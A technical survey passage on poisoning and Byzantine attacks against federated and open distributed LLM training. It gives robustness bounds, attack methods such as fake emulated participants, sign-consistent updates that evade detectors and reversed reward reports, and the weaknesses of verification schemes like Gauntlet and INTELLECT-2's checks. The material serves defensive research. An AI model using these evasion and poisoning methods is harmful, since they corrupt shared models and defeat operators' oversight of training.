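The losses in the proof are smooth and strongly convex, meaning their curvature has an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. The bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts.

A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a small share δ of participants have minima a distance D from everyone else's. Their gradients differ from the others' by μD, so the heterogeneity is about δμ²D², and the limit ζ² allows D to be as large as ζ/(μ√δ). Counting these participants as honest moves the optimum by about δD, or √δ · ζ/μ. A server that returns the midpoint between the two optima is off by half that distance, which gives an excess loss of about δζ²/(8μ). A smaller group of attackers has less weight but can claim more extreme data within the heterogeneity limit, so the loss shrinks only in proportion to δ rather than δ².

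Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a more precise bound and a more realistic measure of heterogeneity. Let Fᵢ be participant i's loss and F the average honest loss. They assume that, at every x,

average over honest participants of ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇F(x)‖²

where ∇ means "the gradient of". If B is 0, then G is the same as ζ. A B above 0 allows honest gradients to differ more when the average gradient is large. This matters even for fitting a line by least squares, where the differences can grow without limit as x moves away from the optimum, so that no fixed G is large enough.

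Suppose F is smooth and strongly convex with least curvature μ, G is above 0, and f of the n participants may be false, with f less than n/2. No algorithm can then guarantee an excess loss below

(1 / 8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

and no guarantee of any size is possible unless f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

The case of five participants fits this exactly. If the honest minima are 0, 1 and 1, the gradients differ from their average by 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3, so G² is 8/9 and B is 0. With μ = 2, f = 2 and n = 5, the bound is (1/16) · 2 · (8/9) = 1/9.

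### Why less than half can be enough

The limit 1/(2 + B²) is one half when B is 0 and lower otherwise. Suppose four participants train a spam filter, and only two of them receive emails containing a certain word. The other two always send a gradient of 0 for that word's parameter. If the two who receive the word send conflicting gradients for it, and one participant may be false, the server can't tell which gradient to trust. At most a quarter of the participants are false, but for this parameter the situation is as bad as if half were.

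The formula gives the same answer. If one of three honest participants sends a gradient v and the other two send 0, the average is v/3. The average squared difference from it is 2v²/9, which is twice the square of the average, so B² is 2 and the limit is 1/(2 + 2), or a quarter.

In an experiment by Allouah and colleagues, ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and one to nine attackers reversed their gradients. Training failed under all four robust rules tested once attackers made up more than a quarter of all participants. The theorem could explain this, though the failure of four rules doesn't prove that every rule would fail at that point.

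### Which rules come close

*Fixing by Mixing* measures the quality of an aggregation rule with a robustness coefficient, κ. A rule with output R has coefficient κ if, for any n updates and every choice of n − f of them,

‖R − average of the chosen updates‖² ≤ κ · (their average squared distance from that average)

The inequality must hold for every choice because the server doesn't know which updates are honest. Take the updates 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with f = 2. The three zeros could be the honest updates, and they don't differ, so R must be 0. But the honest updates could also be 0, 1 and 1. Their average is 2/3 and their average squared distance from it is 2/9, so (2/3)² ≤ κ · 2/9 and κ is at least 2. In general, Allouah and colleagues prove that κ can't be lower than f/(n − 2f).

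*Robust Distributed Learning* connects the coefficient to the damage. Suppose honest participants compute exact gradients, the average honest loss is smooth, and its squared gradient is always at least 2μ times the excess loss. If κB² is below 1, training ends with an excess loss of at most

κG² / (2μ(1 − κB²))

For the five participants, κ = 2 gives an upper bound of 4/9, which equals the median's loss if two participants at 0 are false. The lower bound is 1/9. For a rule with the lowest possible coefficient, the upper bound is always four times the lower bound.

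The table shows the guaranteed coefficients for 100 participants, based on the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing*. A rule may do better than its guarantee. The paper uses a slightly modified version of Krum.

| Rule | 1 may be false | 10 may be false | 40 may be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.01 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 36 |
| Median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.1 | 6.8 | 18 |
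| Krum after mixing | 0.57 | 6.9 | 101 |

The trimmed mean's coefficient stays within a constant factor of the lowest possible value as long as the share of false participants is clearly below half. The median and Krum do not achieve this, because their coefficients stay above a fixed value however few participants are false. Suppose six participants send 1 and five send −1. The average is 0.09, but the median and Krum both return a single participant's value, 1 or −1. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives 0.11.

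*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a remedy called nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. The server then applies an ordinary rule such as Krum. Averaging makes the honest updates more alike, and the combined rule's coefficient is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. That factor is large enough that, with 10 false participants in 100, mixing does not improve the guarantee for Krum.

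Karimireddy and colleagues had earlier proposed bucketing, in which the server groups the updates at random, averages each group and applies a rule to the averages. Bucketing also reaches the bound, but only on average over the random groupings. One false update also distorts its group's average.

Mixing helped far more in experiments than one would expect from the coefficients. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST with 17 participants, four of them attackers, and very uneven data. Accuracy was 98 per cent without an attack. Under the worst of five attacks, mixing raised accuracy from 27 to 79 per cent for the trimmed mean, whose coefficient was already of the best possible order without it, and from 10 to 70 per cent for Krum. The researchers suggest that analysing average cases instead of the worst case might explain the difference.

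### Error that disappears and delay that doesn't

The permanent error in these bounds comes from differences between honest participants' data. If everyone draws from the same data, momentum can average out the differences that remain. The bound is therefore much more serious for hospitals with different patients than for a language model training run whose organisers shuffle the text before assigning it to participants.

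The error can also disappear when the data differ, if one model is optimal for every honest participant, which means that G is 0 in the formula. All honest gradients then approach zero together, and a false update that doesn't shrink with them stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach the optimum in this case if B² is small enough relative to the share of attackers. They argue that the condition typically holds for models with enough parameters to fit all the data. A language model usually can't predict all of its training text perfectly, so the gradients from participants with different kinds of text would probably still point in different directions.

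Delay is harder to avoid. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, prove a lower bound on the number of rounds a run needs. When noise in the gradients is the main obstacle, the number is at least proportional to

(1 + f)/n · σ² / (μe)

where σ² is the variance of one honest participant's gradient and e is how close the loss must get to the best level the server can guarantee. Without false participants, 100 participants need about a hundredth as many rounds as one. If ten may be false, the factor is 11/100, so the run is about as fast as one with nine honest participants. The formula omits a constant, so this is only a rough comparison.

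### Data poisoning against arbitrary updates

In the examples with four and five participants, the false participants send only what an honest participant with different data could have sent. They can therefore cause all the damage in these examples by data poisoning alone. Whether arbitrary updates can do more damage depends on how the system combines updates and on what counts as damage.

The equivalence theorem that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 applies to personal models with convex losses and to false gradients that converge. It also requires a constant learning rate and a penalty that pulls each personal model and the global one together. Finally, anyone who supplies enough data must get a personal model that fits those data, whatever the others send. Under these conditions, an attacker can work out which personal model would pull the global one to the target, and label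 enough examples with it. In a test on MNIST, 2,000 fabricated images were enough to steer the global model despite 60,000 honest ones.

The paper proves that linear and logistic regression meet the requirement about personal models, but neural networks generally don't. Swapping two neurons changes a network's parameters without changing its outputs, so the data don't determine a unique set of parameters. The theory could still apply to training only the last layer of a network, if the attacker can construct inputs that produce any values it wants at that layer. The theorem also assumes that the server adds up the gradients without using a robust aggregation rule, although some versions of the penalty limit the size of each gradient.

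The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues covers robust aggregation and shows that, under data poisoning, no standard gradient-based algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below a constant times (f/n) · ζ²/μ. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves a loss of this order even against arbitrary updates. The proof assumes limited noise and heterogeneity, and a smooth loss whose squared gradient norm is at least 2μ times the excess loss. Some non-convex losses meet this condition, but nobody has shown that those of large language models do. Under these assumptions, defending against arbitrary updates rather than data poisoning alone raises the final loss by at most a constant factor.

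Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a difference in generalisation, which is how well a model does on new data compared with its training data. They measure stability, the most that the loss on any example can change when one honest training example changes. A model that depends heavily on single examples may generalise badly. False participants worsen the bound on stability by an amount proportional to

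- f/(n − f) under data poisoning;
- at least √(f/(n − 2f)) under arbitrary updates, if f is at least n/3.

An example with three participants shows why. The aggregation rule in the paper, SMEA, averages the n − f gradients that vary least among themselves. Suppose the two honest participants send 1 and −1, and the loss keeps any gradient computed from real data within that range. If the false participant sends 2, the server averages 1 and 2 and gets 1.5 instead of 0. The false participant also watches the honest messages, and if a single honest example changes, it sends an enormous number instead. SMEA discards that number and the aggregate returns to about 0, so changing one example has changed the direction of the whole run.

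A data poisoner can't send the value 2 and must choose its data before training starts. It can still cause some instability, because changing one honest example may change which gradients SMEA selects.

Boudou and colleagues proved that, for the aggregation rule SMEA and smooth convex losses with bounded gradients, arbitrary updates can cause greater generalisation error than poisoned data. For some datasets, the error is larger by a factor of at least a constant times (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This fraction equals 2 when a third of the participants are false and about 3 when 7 of 15 are. In simulations with 15 participants, arbitrary updates also did more harm when fewer than a third were false, but it is not known whether the gap there is more than a constant factor.

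The two findings are compatible because a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low loss on new data. The gap also depends on participants reusing a fixed dataset. When honest participants draw fresh examples in every round, as in the 2024 paper, the two kinds of attack lead to comparable losses on new data. Training on each piece of text about once is closer to that setting, so the gap probably matters more for small datasets that participants reuse.

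### What the bounds leave open

All the lower bounds concern the worst data their assumptions allow. The data in a particular run may allow much less damage, and real attackers may not know enough about the honest participants to imitate the worst case. The guarantees can also be far from measured results. Allouah and colleagues compared theirs with experiments on a small least-squares problem. The predicted error rose with the number of attackers in much the same way as the measured error, but once attackers made up more than a quarter of participants, the prediction was higher than the loss before training.

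The bounds may also understate the harm to neural networks. When the loss isn't convex, bounds such as Krum's guarantee and SENTINEL's theorem limit only the size of the gradient, not the excess loss. Even a bound on excess loss limits only an average, so the model could still make severe errors on rare inputs.

The guarantees assume that the operator knows an upper limit, f, on the number of false participants. If the operator sets f too low, the guarantee no longer applies. Setting it too high weakens the guarantee, since raising f from 10 to 40 among 100 participants makes the lowest possible coefficient 16 times larger. A consortium of known hospitals might be able to estimate f, but in an open run where one party can register many identities, the operator may have no sound basis for choosing it.

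## How feasible degradation is in real training runs

The theoretical bounds limit how much damage a given share of false participants can do, but they don't establish how many participants a real attacker could control or how long an operator would take to notice the attack. Researchers disagree about both, so they also disagree about how serious untargeted degradation is.

Mouri and colleagues consider untargeted attacks more severe than targeted ones because untargeted attacks can cripple the whole model. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, users would eventually abandon a crippled model, resulting in denial of service.

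Others find degradation less worrying because damage on that scale is easy to see. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, chose to study backdoors partly because a general loss of accuracy shows up in standard metrics. In their taxonomy for NIST (2025), Vassilev and colleagues agree that these metrics usually expose the attack. But they add that detecting it during testing or deployment may be less desirable, so many defences try to prevent the damage during training.

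The reassuring view assumes that any damage that matters is visible, that the operator notices it in time, and that the operator can restore the run from a saved state.

### Seeing the damage

A model that has fallen to random guessing is obviously broken, but a drop of a few points in accuracy is harder to recognise without an attack-free run for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a company might want to cause such a drop in a competitor's service.

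An attack can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary training problem. Late in the Covenant-72B run, the loss and several other metrics began to level off. Lidin and colleagues reduced the step size applied to the average update from 1 to 0.65, which helped. They don't suggest that anyone attacked the run, but small false updates in a consistent direction could have produced a similar plateau.

Testing a language model run requires little trust, because anyone with the model and some held-out public text can measure the loss. A federated server without such data could ask participants to test the model, but attackers could report any result. The median report would be more reliable if most participants were honest, though honest participants with different data would also get different results.

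A peer-to-peer network may not have a single model to test. Syros and colleagues measured the accuracy of each participant's model on a separate test set and averaged the results. A researcher can calculate that average in a simulation, but not a participant that receives updates only from its neighbours.

### Noticing it in time

An alarm triggered by falling accuracy will miss an attack that only slows improvement. Suppose honest training would add 0.2 percentage points of accuracy per round and an attacker reduces that gain to 0.1. Accuracy still rises every round, but after 100 rounds it is 10 points lower than it would have been without the attack.

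A sudden attack is easier to notice, but any delay in detecting it wastes a lot of compute. In Covenant-72B, a round took about 21 minutes, including 70 seconds for exchanging updates. With the maximum of 20 contributors, each using eight GPUs, a day of ruined training would waste 3,840 GPU-hours.

### Restoring the run

To restore a run, the operator has to choose a checkpoint from before the attack began and then prevent another attack. Suppose the operator saves the model every ten rounds and takes 50 rounds to notice an attack. Each restoration then loses between 50 and 60 rounds of training. An attacker who resumes immediately after each restoration stalls the run indefinitely, though the operator still has a sound model.

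A server that has identified the malicious participants can exclude them and efficiently recover an accurate model with the rest, according to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Identifying them is harder. The paper's attack produced updates with the same pattern of signs in every round, so the paper tested a detector that looked for this consistency. The attackers evaded it by randomly flipping a small portion of the signs each round, which hardly weakened the attack. In an open run, an attacker who is caught may also be able to return under a new identity.

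The reassuring view is therefore convincing for a consortium of known hospitals whose model suddenly collapses, but much less so for an open run that loses a little quality every day.

### How many phones an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most research on poisoning assumes attackers control far too many participants. The assumed share is up to 25 per cent in papers on attacks and up to 50 per cent in papers on defences. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

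Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two kinds of attacker realistic for phones. A data poisoner, who never sees the global model, might reach 0.1 per cent of devices. A model poisoner has to break into each device and might manage 0.01 per cent. The model poisoner could buy phones for about $25 each, pay for access to devices that are already infected, or exploit a flaw in a popular app, and would also need engineers to keep the attack code compatible with an app that changes often. They point out that such a team could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

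At $25 each, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, before wages. A large company or a government could afford that, so 0.01 per cent isn't a firm upper limit. The researchers based their ranges on surveys and discussions among experts rather than on counts of compromised devices.

They tested these shares in simulations with between 1,000 and 34,000 participants, of whom the server picked 25 to 50 per round. Data poisoners trained on examples with false labels. In the researchers' new model-poisoning attack, the attacker trained the global model to increase its loss, then scaled the resulting update to do as much damage as the aggregation rule allowed. The table gives percentage accuracy under plain averaging. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

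| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1 per cent of participants | Model poisoning, 0.01 per cent of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. The table supports this for data poisoning, but a loss of 9 or 10 points to model poisoning would be serious for most services. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, because elsewhere it gives a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and 5 from data poisoning.

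The evidence for simple defences is better. With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or norm bounding, which shortens any update above a set length, attacks at these shares degrade the model by at most about 1 point. In a run of 5,000 rounds where 0.1 per cent of participants used model poisoning, the attack had no effect under Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and the model lost less than 5 points under norm bounding. Norm bounding needs only slightly more computation than averaging, whereas Multi-Krum has to compare every pair of updates.

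Attackers do so little harm at these shares because the server rarely selects them. If it picks 50 participants each round and 0.01 per cent of all participants are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective against consortia of organisations such as banks, even with plain averaging. They consider model poisoning unlikely because it would require an organisation to breach its contract, or an intruder to stay inside professionally maintained systems for a long time. Mouri and colleagues agree that coordinated poisoning is not a realistic threat to such consortia.

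### Fake participants

In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong reply that an attacker doesn't have to compromise anyone's phone. The attacker can instead use one computer to run many copies of an emulator, a program that imitates an Android phone. The attacker fully controls these fake phones and has no security software to evade. Shejwalkar and colleagues had explicitly assumed that production systems keep fake accounts out.

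Fake participants have no genuine data, so Cao and Gong designed an attack that needs only the global models the server sends out. The attacker picks a bad model with parameters x′, for instance by setting them at random. In every round, each fake participant sends

λ · (x′ − xₜ)

which the server treats as a change to add to the current parameters. The factor λ was a million in most tests. Because all the fake participants always point towards the same bad model, their pushes don't cancel out. Under plain averaging, the result is more like an explosion than a steady pull. With 100 fake participants, 1,000 genuine ones and a step size of 0.01, the false updates alone push the model about 909 times as far as the distance to x′.

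In simulations with 1,000 genuine participants, adding ten fake ones reduced models trained with plain averaging to random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, 100 fake participants lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32 per cent and 250 lowered it by 49 per cent. Picking only 1 per cent of participants per round gave little protection, since fake participants made up about the same share of those picked as of the whole group. On Fashion-MNIST, combining the trimmed mean with a limit on update length gave at most 68 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 85 per cent without an attack. A tighter limit blocked more of the attack but also shortened honest updates.

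Cao and Gong also object to the conclusion about plain averaging with few attackers, because a single compromised participant can do great damage if the server picks it near the end of training. They say the probability of this is small, but it depends on how many rounds count as the end. With 0.01 per cent attackers and 50 participants per round, the server has a 39 per cent chance of picking at least one attacker in the last 100 rounds. An operator who keeps the best version of the model, as Shejwalkar and colleagues' measure of impact implicitly assumes, would avoid most of this damage.

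These replies do not settle the question of scale. In a system with a billion phones, an attacker who wanted one fake participant for every ten genuine ones would need to emulate 100 million phones. Cao and Gong argue that emulators are cheap, but do not estimate the cost of an attack that size. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes using fake participants as the simplest attack of this kind, at one end of a spectrum of cost and impact.

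Later work has made attacks with fake participants more effective. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, the attacker chooses a random direction, up or down, for every parameter and keeps to it throughout the run. It estimates the size of honest updates from past global models, then tests whether the global model has moved in the chosen directions. If the attack had no effect, about half of the parameters would still move in the chosen direction by chance. With a million parameters moving independently, the share would rarely differ from 50 per cent by more than 0.15 percentage points, so the attacker could detect even slight progress. If it finds none, it assumes that a defence is filtering out its updates and sends smaller ones. The paper reports that this attack defeated eight defences across five datasets, often reducing the model to random guessing,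 although the attacker didn't know which defence it faced.

Mouri and colleagues doubt that so many fake participants would get past checks that devices are genuine. They propose malware that spreads through infected apps or compromised updates and poisons training on each phone separately. They cite two families of Android malware, Triada and Joker, as precedents. Both spread to real phones, but neither was used to poison a shared model.

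The dispute therefore depends more on whether operators can keep out false identities than on aggregation rules. Simulations can't settle this question, because the researcher chooses the share of attackers in advance.

### One participant in seventeen

Shejwalkar and colleagues' reassuring results depend on an attacker being a tiny share of the participants. Open language model runs have too few participants for that. Covenant-72B included updates from an average of 16.9 participants per round, and at most 20, though Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run. A single attacker whose update is accepted therefore makes up about 6 per cent of an average round, nearly 600 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones.

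The main obstacle to degrading the shared model is the cost of the eight data-centre GPUs each participant is expected to provide, whereas a fake phone needs only part of an ordinary computer. An attacker with the GPUs could do honest work for most of the run and attack when it chose.

The company Prime Intellect admitted only approved participants to INTELLECT-1, and the company Nous Research did the same for Psyche Consilience. Requiring approval makes it harder for an excluded attacker to return, but it doesn't show that a participant's updates are honest. Open runs have to rely more on checking participants' work.

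### Repeating the work

The most direct check is to repeat a participant's computation and compare the results. If a checker in Covenant-72B had repeated the work of one randomly chosen contributor per round, this would have added about 6 per cent to the computation. It would have taken 17 rounds on average, or about six hours, to catch a participant who cheated in every round. A saboteur might do enough damage in that time, or avoid detection for longer by cheating only occasionally.

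The comparison also has to allow for rounding, because different GPUs can give slightly different results for the same calculation. An attacker could hide small changes within that tolerance.

Redoing participants' work takes less computation when they only generate text. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an open run in which Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve a 32-billion-parameter model at mathematics and programming. Outside participants used the current model to write answers, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training itself. Only a trusted cluster changed the parameters, so outsiders couldn't send false gradients, but they could try to supply harmful training examples.

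As a participant's machine generates an answer, it records a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the model in a single pass and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the validator doesn't have to produce the tokens one by one. The check can detect a participant who used a smaller or altered model, and it tolerates ordinary differences between GPUs.

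The validators checked random samples of the submitted work. If a file failed, its sender was penalised and removed. Suppose validators check a share q of files and recognise every false file they check. An attacker then gets k false files accepted in a row with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. If q is 10 per cent, an average of nine false files are accepted before the first is caught, which a saboteur may think is worth the penalty.

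Several of the other checks in INTELLECT-2 targeted participants trying to save work. A fixed formula chose each participant's problems so that nobody could pick easy ones. An answer had to reach the maximum length or finish with an end-of-text token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1, so that participants couldn't save computation by cutting answers short.

The fingerprint shows that the text passed through the right model, but it doesn't prove that the model wrote it. A participant could get a valid fingerprint by running its own text through the model. Jaghouar and colleagues also checked whether the tokens had the probabilities expected if the model had chosen them. That check would probably expose gibberish, but harmful text made of likely words might pass. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the false sum "2 + 2 = 5" passed a similar check.

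Reward checking seems to have a larger gap. Participants ran the model's programs on their own machines, and the only check on reported rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that they fall within set bounds. If four answers deserved rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, a participant could report 0, 0, 1 and 1. These rewards would be within the bounds but would reverse the sign of every advantage, so training would favour the wrong answers. Validators could close this gap by rescoring a sample of the answers.

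### Scoring an update by its effect

Gauntlet, the checking system in Covenant-72B, measures what an update does to the model instead of repeating the work behind it. The validator measures the loss on a small batch of text, applies one participant's update and measures the loss again. The basic score is

loss before the update − loss after it

In the toy model with the loss (x − 3)², an honest update at x = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56 and scores 1.44. The reversed update raises the loss to 5.76 and scores −1.76, while an update of zero scores 0.

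This check is well suited to detecting general degradation because it measures the quantity the attacker wants to raise. It requires far less computation than training, and the validator reduced this further by scoring only some participants each round. The validator kept a long-term ranking so that one lucky or unlucky batch would not decide who contributed. It also ran quick checks on every participant, such as whether their model matched the shared one.

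To catch copying, the validator compared each update's effect on the text assigned to that participant with its effect on other text. An honest update should help more with the text the participant trained on. If an update helped more with other text, the participant received a negative score. Finally, the system scaled updates relative to their median size so that no single update could dominate. If 16 honest updates agreed perfectly, adding one reversed update of the same size would shorten the average step by about 12 per cent. In practice, honest updates partly cancel each other out, so the attacker's relative influence could be larger.

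A more careful attacker could add a small harmful change to an honest update. If the honest part lowers the loss by 0.010 and the harmful part raises it by 0.002, the update still scores 0.008. It would have to compete with other participants' updates, but the validator accepted about 69 per cent of submitted updates. An attacker could also build up a good ranking before sending anything harmful. The damage would then depend on how soon the validator next scored the attacker and how quickly the attacker's ranking fell.

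Like validation loss, the score is unlikely to reveal a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests or a backdoor with a rare trigger. Everyone also has to trust the validator, since a dishonest one could select bad updates and reject good ones.

Pluralis-8B relied more on its operator, which ran the first and last stages and did all the averaging. But outside machines could still submit false weights, which would make the average wrong even if the operator computed it correctly. They could also falsify the activations and gradients they handled, the messages SENTINEL was designed to check.

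### Faults, cheating and sabotage

People have deliberately corrupted systems that learn from the public, including Tay and Gmail's spam filter. Those systems had a single owner and learned from what users sent them, so these attacks are only partial precedents for sabotage by a participant in a shared training run.

In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. The other 7.5 were not necessarily attackers, because the organisers kept more participants active than they needed so that they could quickly replace any who dropped out. The limit of 20 contributors probably doesn't explain every rejection, since the average accepted was well below it. Lidin and colleagues also mention failed checks, low-quality updates and suspected copying. Copying suggests free-riding rather than sabotage, and they do not identify anyone as a saboteur.

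Faults can look like sabotage. In preparatory experiments for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues saw gradients grow steadily and models collapse without any attacker. One cause was a flaw in the training objective, which allowed very large updates when the model moved away from a bad answer. Performance also collapsed late in training when the team used a tool that speeds up PyTorch programs. They suspected a single faulty piece of generated code and turned the tool off. If this had happened in a run where strangers supplied the updates, the operator might well have blamed one of them.

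Stored updates can help narrow down the cause. In a run like Covenant-72B, an operator could recalculate one round's average without a suspect's update and see whether the loss improved. This would take little compute, because the other updates already exist. Doing the same over many rounds would take a lot, because every later update depended on a model that the suspect had helped to change. Even a clear result would show only that the update was harmful, not whether the participant intended the harm.
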